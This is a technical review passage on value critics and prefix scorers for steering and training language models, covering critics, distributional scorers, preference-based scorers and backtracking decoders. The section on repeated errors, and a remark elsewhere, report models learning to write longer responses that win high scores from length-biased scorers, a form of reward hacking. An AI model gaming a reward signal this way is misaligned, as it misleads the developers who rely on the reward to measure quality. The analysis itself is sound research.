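A decoder must compare alternatives that start from the same prefix, whereas Wang and colleagues compared successive points in one response. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) come closer to the decoder's task in *From Outcomes to Steps*. They studied language models that do household tasks in a text-based simulation or shop on a simulated website. From a given point in a task, they sampled several possible actions and ran several rollouts after each. They checked how often PPO's critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the rollouts did.

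The critic did worse the further the agent was from the end of the task. Its explained variance fell, as did its accuracy at ordering actions, which approached 50% in the third of cases furthest from the end. This accuracy improved overall during training, but not steadily. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the critic's errors instead grew towards the end. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things at each position. An agent also sees the results of its actions, which may make success easier to judge as a task nears completion.

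Liu and colleagues show that if a critic's scores can each be wrong by up to d, it is certain to rank two actions correctly only when their true values differ by more than 2d. The VinePPO test counts a score as correct if it is within 0.05 of the true value. A critic that always met that standard could still reverse the order of any two steps whose values differ by less than 0.10, and so could choose badly at most of the steps.

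Their remedy, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts whether the agent will complete the task. SCALE rewards actions that raise this prediction, but gives this reward less weight when the predictions are unreliable. Reliability depends on the Brier score and a form of explained variance that ignores constant errors. For example, adding 0.2 to every prediction of an unbiased critic would leave explained variance unchanged but worsen the Brier score by 0.04.

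SCALE's success rates were up to 4.1 points higher than the best competing method's. On a test of software tool use, removing the reliability weighting lowered the score from 51.75% to 48.00%, and removing the second output lowered it to 43.25%. SCALE's critic also had higher explained variance than PPO's on all five benchmarks, but according to Liu and colleagues' own analysis, this doesn't establish that it orders actions better.

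### From critics to scorers for a frozen model

PPO's critics might rank badly only because their language model keeps changing. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by freezing a 1.5-billion-parameter model and training a critic on solutions the model had already written. They tested the critic on about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 partial solutions, using 20 rollouts from each partial solution as the reference. When the critic's targets are outcomes, this training is nearly the same as training CD-FUDGE with an answer-checking program in place of the reward model.

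| Source of the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 solutions to the same problem | 0.164 |
| Critic, mixed targets (m = 0.95), unseen data | 0.169 |
| Critic, outcome targets, unseen data | 0.161 |
| Critic, outcome targets, data seen in training | 0.152 |

The problem's average reward gives every partial solution to that problem the same score, so it can't rank next steps. On unseen data, the critic's error was almost the same as that average's. Some of the critic's error comes from the reference values, since even a perfect critic would have an average error of about 0.09 on prefixes with an even chance of success. But in a related test with a 3-billion-parameter model, averaging just two rollouts from each prefix gave a lower error than the critic in all five subject areas, even though the critic had trained on the test data.

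This result and Wang and colleagues' frozen-model test both suggest that a changing language model isn't the main reason critics rank poorly. Noisy human labels can't be the reason either, because programs supplied the rewards. Label noise could still be an additional problem for Mudgal and colleagues' scorers. Their 63% accuracy was for finished responses, so poor ranking of unfinished math solutions can't directly explain it.

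Scoring chat replies might be easier than scoring proofs. A reader can often tell from the first lines of a reply whether it is polite and relevant, but a single wrong symbol can ruin a proof. Mudgal and colleagues also used millions of conversations, while Chen and colleagues' test had about 1,000 problems.

Scorers for frozen models can be useful even in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues' scorer in *Q♯* raised accuracy on grade-school problems by about nine points, which random ranking couldn't have done. Tests that count every step equally may underestimate such a scorer, because most steps barely affect the result. A scorer can rank most next steps little better than chance and still help if it correctly ranks the few that determine whether the solution succeeds.

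## Value-learning methods for noisy rewards

Mudgal and colleagues asked for value-learning methods better suited to noisy rewards but didn't say what such a method should do. It should average out fresh noise, so that if a half-written goldfish poem has a true value of 1.2, one lucky ending with a reward of 2.0 doesn't decide the prediction. It should also avoid overrating prefixes whose estimates are high by luck, which is a separate problem because a decoder picks the prefix with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Finally, if the reward model adds 0.5 to every long poem, the method should limit the damage, even though extra rollouts can't reveal that error.

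Most of the candidate methods come from work on mathematics, where a program supplies exact rewards. Their results are therefore good evidence of how the methods handle random variation in a response's continuation, but much weaker evidence of how they handle wrong rewards.

### Double estimators

Mudgal and colleagues presented CD-Q in its simplest form and suggested improving it with techniques from Rainbow. Rainbow is a 2018 system that combines six additions to DQN, the algorithm that inspired CD-Q. They didn't single out any of the six, but double estimators and distributional values are the most relevant to noise.

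DQN's training target uses the value of the best next action, which turns random errors into a consistent overestimate. Suppose four possible next blocks of a poem are all worth 0.5, and a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the four scores averages 0.71, so a target built from it is 0.21 too high on average, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier prefixes. Double Q-learning trains two estimators, one to choose the best action and the other to supply its value. If their errors are independent, the second estimator's score for the chosen block averages 0.50, which is the true value.

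Double estimators would help CD-Q little, because its target is an average over the next tokens and so doesn't favor the overrated ones. They would suit FaRMA better, because its training rule takes a maximum.

Blockwise control also takes a maximum, but only when it chooses text. A second scorer would give a less biased estimate of the chosen block's value without changing the choice. Averaging the two scorers' outputs before choosing would improve the choice, but would require running both models.

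Neither approach removes errors that both scorers learned from the same reward model. If the reward model causes half of the error variance in the example, the second scorer still overrates the chosen block by 0.10 on average.

### Learning the distribution of rewards

*Q♯* uses a distributional prefix scorer, which predicts how likely each possible reward is, whereas an ordinary scorer predicts only the average reward. For yes-or-no rewards, the *Q♯* scorer predicts the chance of success and trains with cross-entropy. For other rewards, Zhou and colleagues propose dividing the range into bins and training the scorer to put high probability on the bin that contains the actual reward. The targets are the final rewards of rollouts, so they don't shift as the scorer changes. One trained scorer works for every λ, because the decoder uses λ only when it computes the exponential average.

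Cross-entropy should help with fresh noise because it gives more weight to more predictable outcomes, while squared error treats all outcomes as equally noisy. The outcome after a prefix with a 2% chance of success has a variance of 0.02, compared with 0.25 after a prefix with an even chance. In the gradient, cross-entropy divides each error by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. Random flips remove most of this advantage. If 20% of rewards flip, the 2% chance becomes 21% and the variance rises to 0.17, not far below 0.25.

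Zhou and colleagues tested the loss on mathematics problems with exact rewards. After one round of training, replacing squared error with cross-entropy raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3% on grade-school problems and from 65.4% to 67.4% on competition problems. Training on every prefix after a chosen point, instead of only one prefix per rollout, helped more, raising accuracy by 1.8 and 2.9 points, respectively.

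*Q♯* can also correct the scores of overrated prefixes. In each round, the current scorer steers the language model up to a random point, the unsteered base model finishes the response, and the scorer learns from the result. The decoder chooses overrated prefixes more often, so the scorer soon receives more evidence about them. A second round added 1.2 points on grade-school problems and 1.1 on competition problems. This correction works because the program grades the answers correctly. If a reward model overrated long poems, each new round would collect more long poems with inflated scores.

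Learning the distribution can even make wrong rewards more harmful, depending on how the decoder uses it. If 25% of rewards flip at random, correct responses have a mean reward of 0.75 and incorrect ones 0.25. *Q♯* can't multiply the odds of a correct response over an incorrect one by more than 3, however large λ is. A decoder that uses the mean multiplies them by exp(0.5λ), which grows without limit as λ increases. A developer who expects flipped rewards could still learn the distribution but use its mean for decoding.

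Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment directly relevant to the accuracy check in controlled decoding. They used the scorer's value at the end marker to judge finished solutions. Choosing the best of eight solutions this way raised accuracy from 69.1% to 85.9% on grade-school problems with one base model, and from 43.9% to 54.0% on competition problems with another. Random ranking would have left accuracy unchanged. A majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no scorer, did about as well on the first task and better on the second. Still, the experiment shows that a prefix scorer can judge finished responses well when its rewards are exact and the test resembles its training data.

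*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar idea to long solutions. It trains a classifier on 2.5 million solutions written by DeepSeek models and uses it to choose among blocks of text. As in *FUDGE*, every token receives the label of the whole response, but there are three labels: correct, incorrect, and cut off by the length limit. A solution that is cut off gets no reward even if its reasoning was sound, and the third label keeps the classifier from learning to treat it as a wrong answer.

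### Smoothed targets over many bins

*Start Classifying* (2026) tests whether a critic learns better by predicting probabilities for many bins, even if PPO uses only the average. Its method, HL-Gauss PPO, has four steps:

1. **Bins.** The method divides a range of values into equal bins. For example, eight bins of width 0.2 between −0.3 and 1.3 have centres at −0.2, 0, 0.2 and so on up to 1.2. The range extends beyond 0 and 1 to leave room for smoothing.
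2. **Smoothed target.** It centres a normal curve with standard deviation σ on the target value and gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. For a reward of 1 and σ = 0.1, the bin centred on 1 gets 0.68 and the bins on either side get 0.16 each.
3. **Cross-entropy.** The critic outputs a probability pᵢ for each bin. Training minimises −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, where qᵢ is the target share for bin i.
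4. **Expectation.** The value is Σ pᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the centre of bin i. PPO receives only this number.

If a prefix leads to success 70% of the time, the best prediction puts 70% of the probability around 1 and 30% around 0, which gives a value of 0.70. If 20% of the rewards flip, those shares become 62% and 38%, and the value falls to 0.62. A critic trained with squared error would converge to the same wrong value. The smoothing only spreads the target over neighbouring bins, so it doesn't correct wrong rewards.

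The paper compares several critics in otherwise identical PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows average results over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem. The last column, pass@256, is the share of problems solved at least once.

| Critic | Average accuracy | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two bins, success or failure | 15.50% | 45.67% |
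| Many bins, target in a single bin | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Many bins, target split between two | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| Many bins, smoothed target (HL-Gauss) | 18.74% | 48.06% |

The critic with two bins achieved about three quarters of the gain in pass@256 but none of the gain in average accuracy. Using many bins but putting the whole target in one of them gave the lowest average accuracy, so spreading the target seems to matter most. The gain in pass@256 is less certain than it looks, because the five sets contain only about 220 problems, of which HL-Gauss solved about 20 more than ordinary PPO. But average accuracy also rose from 15.33% to 17.18% for a second language model, and from 44.91% to 47.13% on question answering with a search engine.

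The paper acknowledges that squared error is statistically consistent, meaning that it finds the correct average given enough data and successful training, so the benefit must come from easier training. The paper suggests that a critic with many outputs gives the network more varied gradients and that smoothing discourages extreme predictions, but it presents neither as a complete explanation.

The HL-Gauss critic was more accurate than the squared-error critic, with a Brier score of 0.164 on 7,680 partial solutions, about 19% lower. The difference was largest where the true chance of success was below one half. There the HL-Gauss critic scored 0.121 and the squared-error critic scored 0.296, because the squared-error critic overrated solutions that were likely to fail. That error would mislead a decoder. The rewards in this experiment were exact, so the results show that HL-Gauss helps with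 random yes-or-no outcomes, but not that it helps when the labels are wrong.

### Showing the critic other responses

VinePPO reduces noise by averaging the outcomes of new rollouts from every step. Manvi and colleagues instead reuse complete responses to the same prompt. To score a prefix, their critic takes as input up to 32 other responses along with their rewards. The average of those rewards already estimates the prompt's value, and the responses show which approaches tend to succeed. An ordinary critic has to infer from the prefix alone what a good answer looks like and how the language model is likely to continue.

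The critic's input must not include the outcome it is meant to predict. If it did, the critic would minimise its loss by copying the outcome, so its prediction would equal the reward at every token. PPO, which learns from the difference between the two, would then learn nothing. When Manvi and colleagues tried this, the training loss fell to zero, but on new data the predictions had zero correlation with those of their properly trained critic. Their general rule is that, given the prefix, any extra information the critic receives must be independent of the next token. This rule allows other responses to the same prompt but excludes the rest of the response being scored.

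The accuracy test used estimates of the true values at nine points in each of 16 solutions, with eight rollouts per point. Letting the critic read other responses reduced its average squared error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a solution, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third, and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last. The ordinary critic was a weak baseline, because its error of 0.29 in the middle third is higher than always predicting 0.5 could produce, which is at most 0.25.

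The benefit grows slowly with the number of responses. Manvi and colleagues report loss rather than accuracy, and find that it falls in proportion to k^(−0.16), where k is the number of responses in the context. Doubling k therefore reduces the loss by about 10%, and going from 1 response to 32 reduces it by about 43%.

The better critic improved PPO only when training depended on the critic's predictions. Manvi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 responses and tested it on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When PPO scored each token only by the change in the critic's prediction, accuracy was 29.3% with their critic and 11.5% with an ordinary one. GRPO reached 19.0%. When PPO relied mainly on the final reward, the two critics gave similar accuracy (16.6% and 17.3%).

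To use this method for controlled decoding, the language model would have to finish 32 responses before starting the steered one, and best-of-32 could simply return the best of those. A developer could instead use the critic to train an ordinary prefix scorer. Manvi and colleagues tried something similar. They trained a new critic, which didn't see the extra responses, on the better critic's predictions, which vary less than single outcomes. On new data, the new critic's predictions had a correlation of only 0.57 with the better critic's, or 0.70 if it also read the correct answer. They conclude that the new critic was limited by missing information rather than noisy targets. This suggests that removing sampling noise wouldn't be enough to produce a good scorer, at least in mathematics, where knowing the answer helps so much.

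The experiments used exact rewards, and the theoretical analysis includes only the noise from random continuations. If a reward model supplied the scores, random errors in 32 of them would partly cancel, but a bias towards length could become easier to learn because the context would contain many long responses with high scores.

### Flipping a quarter of the rewards

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested VIMPO, a value-based method, with wrong rewards. VIMPO derives values from how the language model's own probabilities have changed since training began, without a separate critic.

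This is possible because the decoding rule changes a token's probability in a known way based on its value, so we can work out the value from the change. In the first goldfish example with λ = 1, steering raised the probability of "new" from 0.30 to 0.50. The logarithm of 0.50/0.30 is about 0.50, and subtracting the divergence of 0.10 leaves 0.40, which is the difference between the value of "new" (1.2) and the average value under the steered probabilities (0.80).

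VIMPO applies the same relation to a model in training. At each token, it computes

β × ln(current probability / original probability) − β × divergence,

where β plays the role of 1/λ. Added up over a response, these amounts should equal the final reward minus the value of the prompt. VIMPO estimates the prompt's value from the average reward of eight responses and penalises the squared difference between the two sides. It then uses the amount at each token to decide how much to raise or lower that token's probability.

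In the noise test, Kang and colleagues flipped each response's reward with probability 25%. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with VIMPO or GRPO and measured accuracy against the correct answers.

| Test | GRPO, flipped rewards | VIMPO, flipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.9% | 32.3% |
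| Average | 32.2% | 35.9% |

With noisy rewards, VIMPO led by 3.7 points on average, compared with 2.1 points with correct rewards. The results with correct rewards come from longer training, so this difference doesn't show that VIMPO's advantage grows with noise. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the experiment didn't include PPO or any other method with a separate critic.

Kang and colleagues suggest that VIMPO is less sensitive to noisy rewards because a wrong reward doesn't directly set the size of the update at each token, as it does in GRPO. That is plausible, but their test doesn't isolate this effect. VIMPO also did better with correct rewards, so it may simply learn faster.

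The flips were independent, so this tests fresh noise. Flipping 25% of the rewards halves the average reward difference between correct and incorrect responses, so a method needs about four times as many responses to measure that difference equally well. Correct responses still receive higher rewards on average, and both methods raised accuracy above the base model's 21.1%. The result is hard to transfer to controlled decoding because VIMPO changes the language model's weights, which a prefix scorer leaves unchanged.

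### Comparing prefixes of the same problem

A scorer can learn which of two prefixes is better instead of predicting a value for each one separately. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) do this in *From Correctness to Utility*, using six small language models called students. Each student tries to solve a problem eight times from scratch and eight times from each prefix. The increase in the student's success rate is the prefix's gain. Zhou et al. put the students' gains on a common scale, average them, and compare prefixes of the same problem.

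Luck in 48 continuations can easily reverse such a comparison, so a difference counts only if it exceeds a margin. The margin is either a value based on the distribution of differences across all pairs or a multiple of 0.125/N, whichever is larger. Here N is the number of students, and 0.125 is how much one continuation changes a student's success rate. If a pair falls within the margin and the students broadly agree on its direction, the method labels it a tie and trains the scorer to give each prefix a 50% chance of being better. If the students disagree, the method discards the pair, which happens to only 3.7% of pairs.

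The margin of 0.125/N is too small to give much protection against luck by itself. With six students, it is about 0.02, but the difference between two prefixes that each succeed half the time has a standard error of about 0.10. The protection must come mainly from the threshold based on all pairs and from the ties. The paper's comparisons vary the amount of data, the weight of each student and the size of the scorer, so they don't show how much the margin contributes.

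Zhou, Cao and Ye stress that gain differs from value because it subtracts the success rate without the prefix. But both prefixes in a pair belong to the same problem, so the same rate is subtracted from each and doesn't affect the comparison. The method therefore learns to rank prefixes by their ordinary values, averaged over several language models.

The scorer trained on pairs learns the ranking well. When it guided a search that kept the best of 100 partial solutions at each stage, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 78.0% of 500 competition problems. The same model solved 66.0% with a scorer trained on values from the same set of solutions, and 74.6% with the best competing scorer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 73.6%, 53.0% and 65.6%. Since the subtraction cancels, the improvement over the value-trained scorer probably comes from the pairwise training, the ties or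 the use of several students.

In controlled decoding, a scorer trained with squared error can achieve a low loss just by recognising the prompt. Pairwise training on prefixes of the same problem also avoids this weakness, because recognising the prompt does not lower the loss. One could apply this method to chat by scoring rollouts with a reward model, but the comparisons would then include that model's errors.

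Averaging over students has a drawback, because a prefix's value depends on who continues it. The scorer worked better for a weaker language model when the researchers gave more weight to weak students, and better for a stronger one when they gave more weight to strong students. A developer who steers a single base model could use that model to generate the continuations.

### Learning values directly from preferences

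Preference labels usually reach a prefix scorer through a reward model. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward model. The base model completes a partial response once by greedy decoding and several times by sampling. A judge decides whether each sampled completion beats the greedy one, and a small model learns to predict from the prefix how likely a sampled completion is to win. As in *Q♯*, this scorer then steers the base model to new prefixes, and the process repeats.

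Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a win equal the difference in reward between the two completions. Every candidate token at a given point is compared with the same greedy completion, so that completion's unknown reward cancels in the decoding rule.

In theory, PITA should use an exponential average over the endings, but in practice it predicts the average chance of winning. Suppose that after one token, every ending has a 50% chance of winning, while after an alternative token, half the endings have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. PITA scores both tokens at 0, while the exponentially weighted values at λ = 1 are 0 and 1.5. This simplification means the decoder can miss some good endings, but it also means that random mistakes by the judge don't raise a prefix's score merely by making its results more spread out.

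Bobbili and colleagues tested PITA on grade-school mathematics, using preferences from another language model. They compared it with *Q♯* trained on exact rewards and *Q♯* trained on a reward model learned from preference pairs.

| Method | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, majority of eight | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.1% | 85.8% | – |
| *Q♯*, exact rewards | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
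| *Q♯*, learned reward model | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |

PITA performed nearly as well as the scorer trained on exact rewards, but its output diverged more than twice as far from the base model. Bobbili and colleagues mention noisy preference data as one reason to avoid reward models, but this experiment doesn't vary the noise. Errors in the preferences also remain when the reward model is removed. Flipped decisions shrink the differences between prefixes just as they shrink a reward model's margins, and if the judge favours long answers, PITA learns that preference directly.

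### Errors that repeat

Of these experiments, the one using *Q♯* with a learned reward model comes closest to testing fixed error. Replacing exact rewards with the reward model lowered single-attempt accuracy by 11 points, to slightly below the base model's. With about 1,300 test problems, the small gap with the base model could be chance.

Steering with the scorer lowered the accuracy of a majority vote among eight answers from 85.8% to 78.1%. The vote would have removed many of the scorer's mistakes if they had varied randomly from one attempt to the next. The scorer seems instead to have repeated its errors, pushing many of the eight attempts towards the same wrong answers.

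The experiment doesn't identify where the error came from. Bobbili and colleagues found that the reward model was sensitive to the amount of training data, so it may have had too little. Their figures for the base model and for *Q♯* with exact rewards are also identical to those Zhou and colleagues published, which suggests that Bobbili and colleagues copied them and that the training conditions may have differed.

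Repeated errors also appeared when Zhou, Cao and Ye trained a language model with scorers as the only source of reward. Two competing scorers favored longer responses. The language model improved at first, but its accuracy then fell as it learned to write longer responses that earned high scores. Final accuracy was 47.9% and 48.8% with those scorers, compared with 57.2% with Zhou, Cao and Ye's scorer. Part of their training data may explain the difference. They compared prefixes from different solutions only if the lengths were within 5% of each other, so their scorer couldn't rely on length in those comparisons.

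Matching lengths is one of the few repairs that target a fixed error, and it works only for a bias the developer already suspects. It would also be less effective if a reward model supplied the rewards, because two prefixes of equal length can lead to finished responses of different lengths, and a biased reward model would still give the longer one a higher reward. Detecting an unknown bias requires information from outside the reward model, such as the human labels that Frankel and colleagues use to correct a teacher model.

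Kang and colleagues' experiment could test repeated errors if the program always accepted one particular kind of wrong answer, instead of flipping a random quarter of the rewards. Suppose the base model is right 50% of the time and gives that kind of wrong answer 5% of the time. A method that learned these rewards perfectly would raise the probability of both by the same factor. Once it had eliminated every unrewarded response, 1 response in 11 would still be wrong, and further training on the same rewards would not favor the right answers over the wrong ones.

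## What a weak scorer does to generated text

A prefix scorer that ranks only 63% of pairs correctly can still improve what a language model writes. When a decoder chooses among eight candidates, the one with the highest score usually isn't the best, but on average it is better than one picked at random. However, a decoder may use the scorer dozens of times in one response, so small mistakes can add up.

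### What 63% accuracy is worth

Suppose the quality of the base model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The chance that the scorer ranks two independently sampled responses correctly is then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A decoder that keeps the highest-scoring of eight responses gains ρ times that amount in quality.

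| | Prefix scorer | Reward model | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.63 | 0.709 | 1 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Gain from the best of eight, in standard deviations | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1.42 |
| Chance that the choice beats one more random response | 66% | 74% | 89% |

The scorer achieves about two thirds of the reward model's gain. To match the full gain, it would have to choose among about 43 responses instead of eight.

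These figures assume that the test labels are correct. If 20% of them were flipped at random, the true accuracies would be higher, and the gains would be about 0.90 and 1.27. The calculation also assumes that accuracy on Anthropic's pairs carries over to the base model's own responses, and that the highest scores are as reliable as the rest, which is doubtful when K is large. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a paper on step-by-step reasoning, notes that learned scorers can overrate unfinished answers and that optimising hard against them can exploit their errors.

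### One choice or many

Blockwise control chooses several times per response. To extend the model, suppose a response's quality is the sum of equal, independent contributions from its blocks, and the decoder always chooses among eight candidates. The total gain then depends on how the scorer's accuracy changes as the blocks get shorter. Accuracy might stay at 63%, or it might fall because the differences between blocks shrink while the scorer's typical error stays the same size.

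| Choices per response | Maximum divergence from base model | Gain if accuracy stays at 63% | Gain if errors stay the same size | Accuracy if errors stay the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 63% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 57% |
| 60 | 72 | 4.38 | 0.61 | 52% |

If the scorer's accuracy stays constant, four choices gain twice as much as one. Extra choices gain almost nothing if the size of its errors stays constant instead, and they mainly move the text further from the base model.

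When K is about 340, best-of-K has a maximum divergence of 4.8, and selecting with the reward model would gain about 1.8 standard deviations. Four blockwise choices would gain 1.7 if the scorer judged blocks as accurately as the reward model judges whole responses, but only 1.1 if the scorer were 63% accurate. Under this model, blockwise control with a weak scorer should help, but less than best-of-K at the same divergence.

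Mudgal and colleagues found this pattern when they tried to make replies more helpful and less harmful. They used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to compare the steered replies with the base model's. Tokenwise control improved the replies little, while blockwise control improved them substantially with either scorer. Neither scorer matched best-of-K. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q again fell short of best-of-K, though it did better than a model trained with IPO, a relative of DPO.

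Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same divergence, as one would expect if the scorer distinguishes poorly between short pieces of text. The experiments used blocks of up to 32 tokens because longer ones would have removed the efficiency advantage over best-of-K. When the reward was response length, which CD-Q predicted well, blockwise control did match best-of-K, with a much smaller K.

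Some of the improvement in helpfulness may reflect a bias towards length. Steering with the helpfulness scorer alone made replies longer. Mudgal and colleagues shortened them by adding a penalty during decoding, but the win rate also fell. The experiment can't show whether the longer replies were more helpful or whether the scorer and the judge both favoured length.

These results date from 2024 and come mostly from one small model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a much newer reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the base model's replies 8.03 on average. Guidance at every token raised the score to 8.12, and best-of-64 raised it to 8.67. The contrast is similar to the earlier one, but the token-level method applied an ordinary reward model to unfinished text,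 so the comparison doesn't test a trained prefix scorer.

Tokenwise control with a trained scorer did somewhat better in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026). It raised the share of harmless replies from 84% to 90.5% on Anthropic's prompts, from 76% to 79.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 88.5% on BeaverTails. The standard errors of the steered results were 2 to 3 points, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance. Its task was easier than that of Mudgal and colleagues' scorers, because this scorer only had to predict whether a reply would be safe.

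### Small errors over many tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues use two examples to show how tokenwise control can fail even when every prediction is nearly right. In the first, described earlier, a scorer overrates one of two equally good tokens. The base model writes a string of H letters, choosing *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability each time. A string is acceptable if it contains no *c*, and the ideal decoder would produce every acceptable string equally often.

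After h letters without a *c*, the true value is (2/3)^(H−h), the chance that the remaining letters also avoid *c*. Suppose the scorer is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. The decoder multiplies each letter's base probability by the scorer's value, as *FUDGE* does, so it writes *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. The table below uses the earlier error of 8% (ε = 0.08).

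The expected excess of *a*s grows in proportion to H, but the random variation in their number grows only with √H. Measured in standard deviations of that variation, the excess is

ε√H / (2 + ε).

Total variation distance measures how far the output distribution is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions, and it ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap.

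| Length of string | Excess of *a*s, in standard deviations | Distance from the ideal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 2,500 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 0.95 |

As long as the distance is small, it grows roughly with ε√H, so a string four times as long is about twice as far from the ideal. Every string is still acceptable, because the scorer never gives a positive value to a prefix containing *c*. But the decoder produces strings with many *a*s too often, which reduces variety. In a chat reply, the same kind of error could gradually push the text toward a certain tone or sentence length. In controlled decoding, overrating a token's value by 0.077 at λ = 1 has the same effect as the 8% error here.

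In the second example, the scorer is always one step late. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. With λ = H, an ideal decoder for the whole string would write 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the value it should have had before its last digit, which is never wrong by more than a factor of two. Both candidates for the next digit therefore get the same value, so steering has no effect and the decoder still writes 1 half the time.

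A goldfish poem could have the same problem if the scorer didn't detect that "endless" was a mistake until after the next word. An ordinary decoder can't remove a word it has already generated, so only a decoder that can go back could use this information.

### Backtracking as a random walk

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, allows the decoder to go back. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty response at the root and finished responses at the leaves. At each step it can add a token or delete the last one:

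1. The weight for adding a token is the base model's probability for that token times the scorer's value for the longer prefix.
2. The weight for deleting the last token is the scorer's value for the current prefix.
3. The algorithm chooses one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.

Suppose the scorer gives an unfinished poem a 0.60 chance of success. The candidates "endless", "new" and "like" have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scorer values them at 0.40, 0.90 and 0.65. Multiplying each probability by its value gives weights of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.13. These add up to 0.60, the same as the weight for deletion, so the algorithm goes back half the time. If the scorer had overrated the current prefix at 0.90, the algorithm would go back 60% of the time.

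When the scorer is one step late, VGB usually has about a 65% chance of deleting a 0 and only a 41% chance of deleting a 1, so it uses the late information that the ordinary decoder does not use.

Over many steps, the walk visits each finished response in proportion to its base probability times a weight set by its final reward, which is exp(λr) in controlled decoding terms. This is because the link between a prefix and a longer one has the same total weight in both directions, and a finished response has only one link, whose weight depends on the final reward rather than the scorer's earlier predictions. Errors at unfinished prefixes change how long the walk takes, but not the proportions in which it eventually produces finished responses.

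VGB could use the prefix scorer for unfinished text and the reward model for finished text. The scorer's failure to reproduce the reward model, reflected in the gap between 63% and 71%, would then no longer bias the final distribution, though the reward model's own mistakes would remain.

VGB's main guarantee requires access to the exact final reward, and every predicted value must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. The bound on the number of steps then grows roughly with H²(1 + ε)⁴. The true values are averages of exp(λr), so an error of 0.5 in the exponentially weighted value becomes a factor of 1.65 at λ = 1, which multiplies the bound by about 7. At λ = 10, the same error multiplies it by nearly 500 million. The guarantee is therefore of little use when steering is strong and the scorer is inaccurate.

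A second, weaker guarantee doesn't require the exact final reward and needs the predictions to be accurate only on average, in a sense that still limits large errors. Under this guarantee, most of the ideal decoder's typical responses won't be much too rare in VGB's output, and the bound on the number of steps grows with H⁵. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the decoder can't check the final reward, no algorithm can achieve even this guarantee from a low average squared error alone. This matters for prefix scorers because they usually learn by minimising squared error.

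### What backtracking costs

When the scorer's values are consistent with each other, VGB moves forwards and backwards equally often. Such a walk takes on the order of H² steps to advance H tokens, or thousands of steps for a sixty-token poem. The walk may also end at an unfinished response, and repeating it until it ends at a finished one raises the total to roughly H³ steps. Modifying the walk to stay longer at finished responses reduces the total to roughly H².

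Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on strings of balanced brackets. They trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then gave it an opening made only of round ones. The model completed this opening correctly 2.8% of the time. A scorer trained on 10,000 completions guided each method. The table shows results for 3,000 completions generated without access to the true final reward.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
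|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenwise control, no backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of eight at every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. The version with momentum was much faster than the basic version and slightly more accurate, but in a separate test it lost most of VGB's advantage in matching the ideal distribution. Choosing the best of eight tokens was the most accurate method in the table but produced few distinct answers.

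VGB's accuracy looks less impressive if a program can check finished answers, because four independent attempts without backtracking would include a correct one about 97% of the time and take only 68 steps. Backtracking is more useful when no such check exists, when a single attempt rarely succeeds, or when the developer wants the right mix of answers. VGB matched the ideal distribution of bracket positions better than tokenwise control on all 12 openings tested, even when both methods had the true final reward.

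The benefit was less consistent on more realistic text. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB came closer to the right mix of lengths but did about as well as tokenwise control on the other two measures. VGB's accuracy advantage on this task disappeared when the scorer used only the network's internal state at the last token, instead of an average over all the tokens so far.

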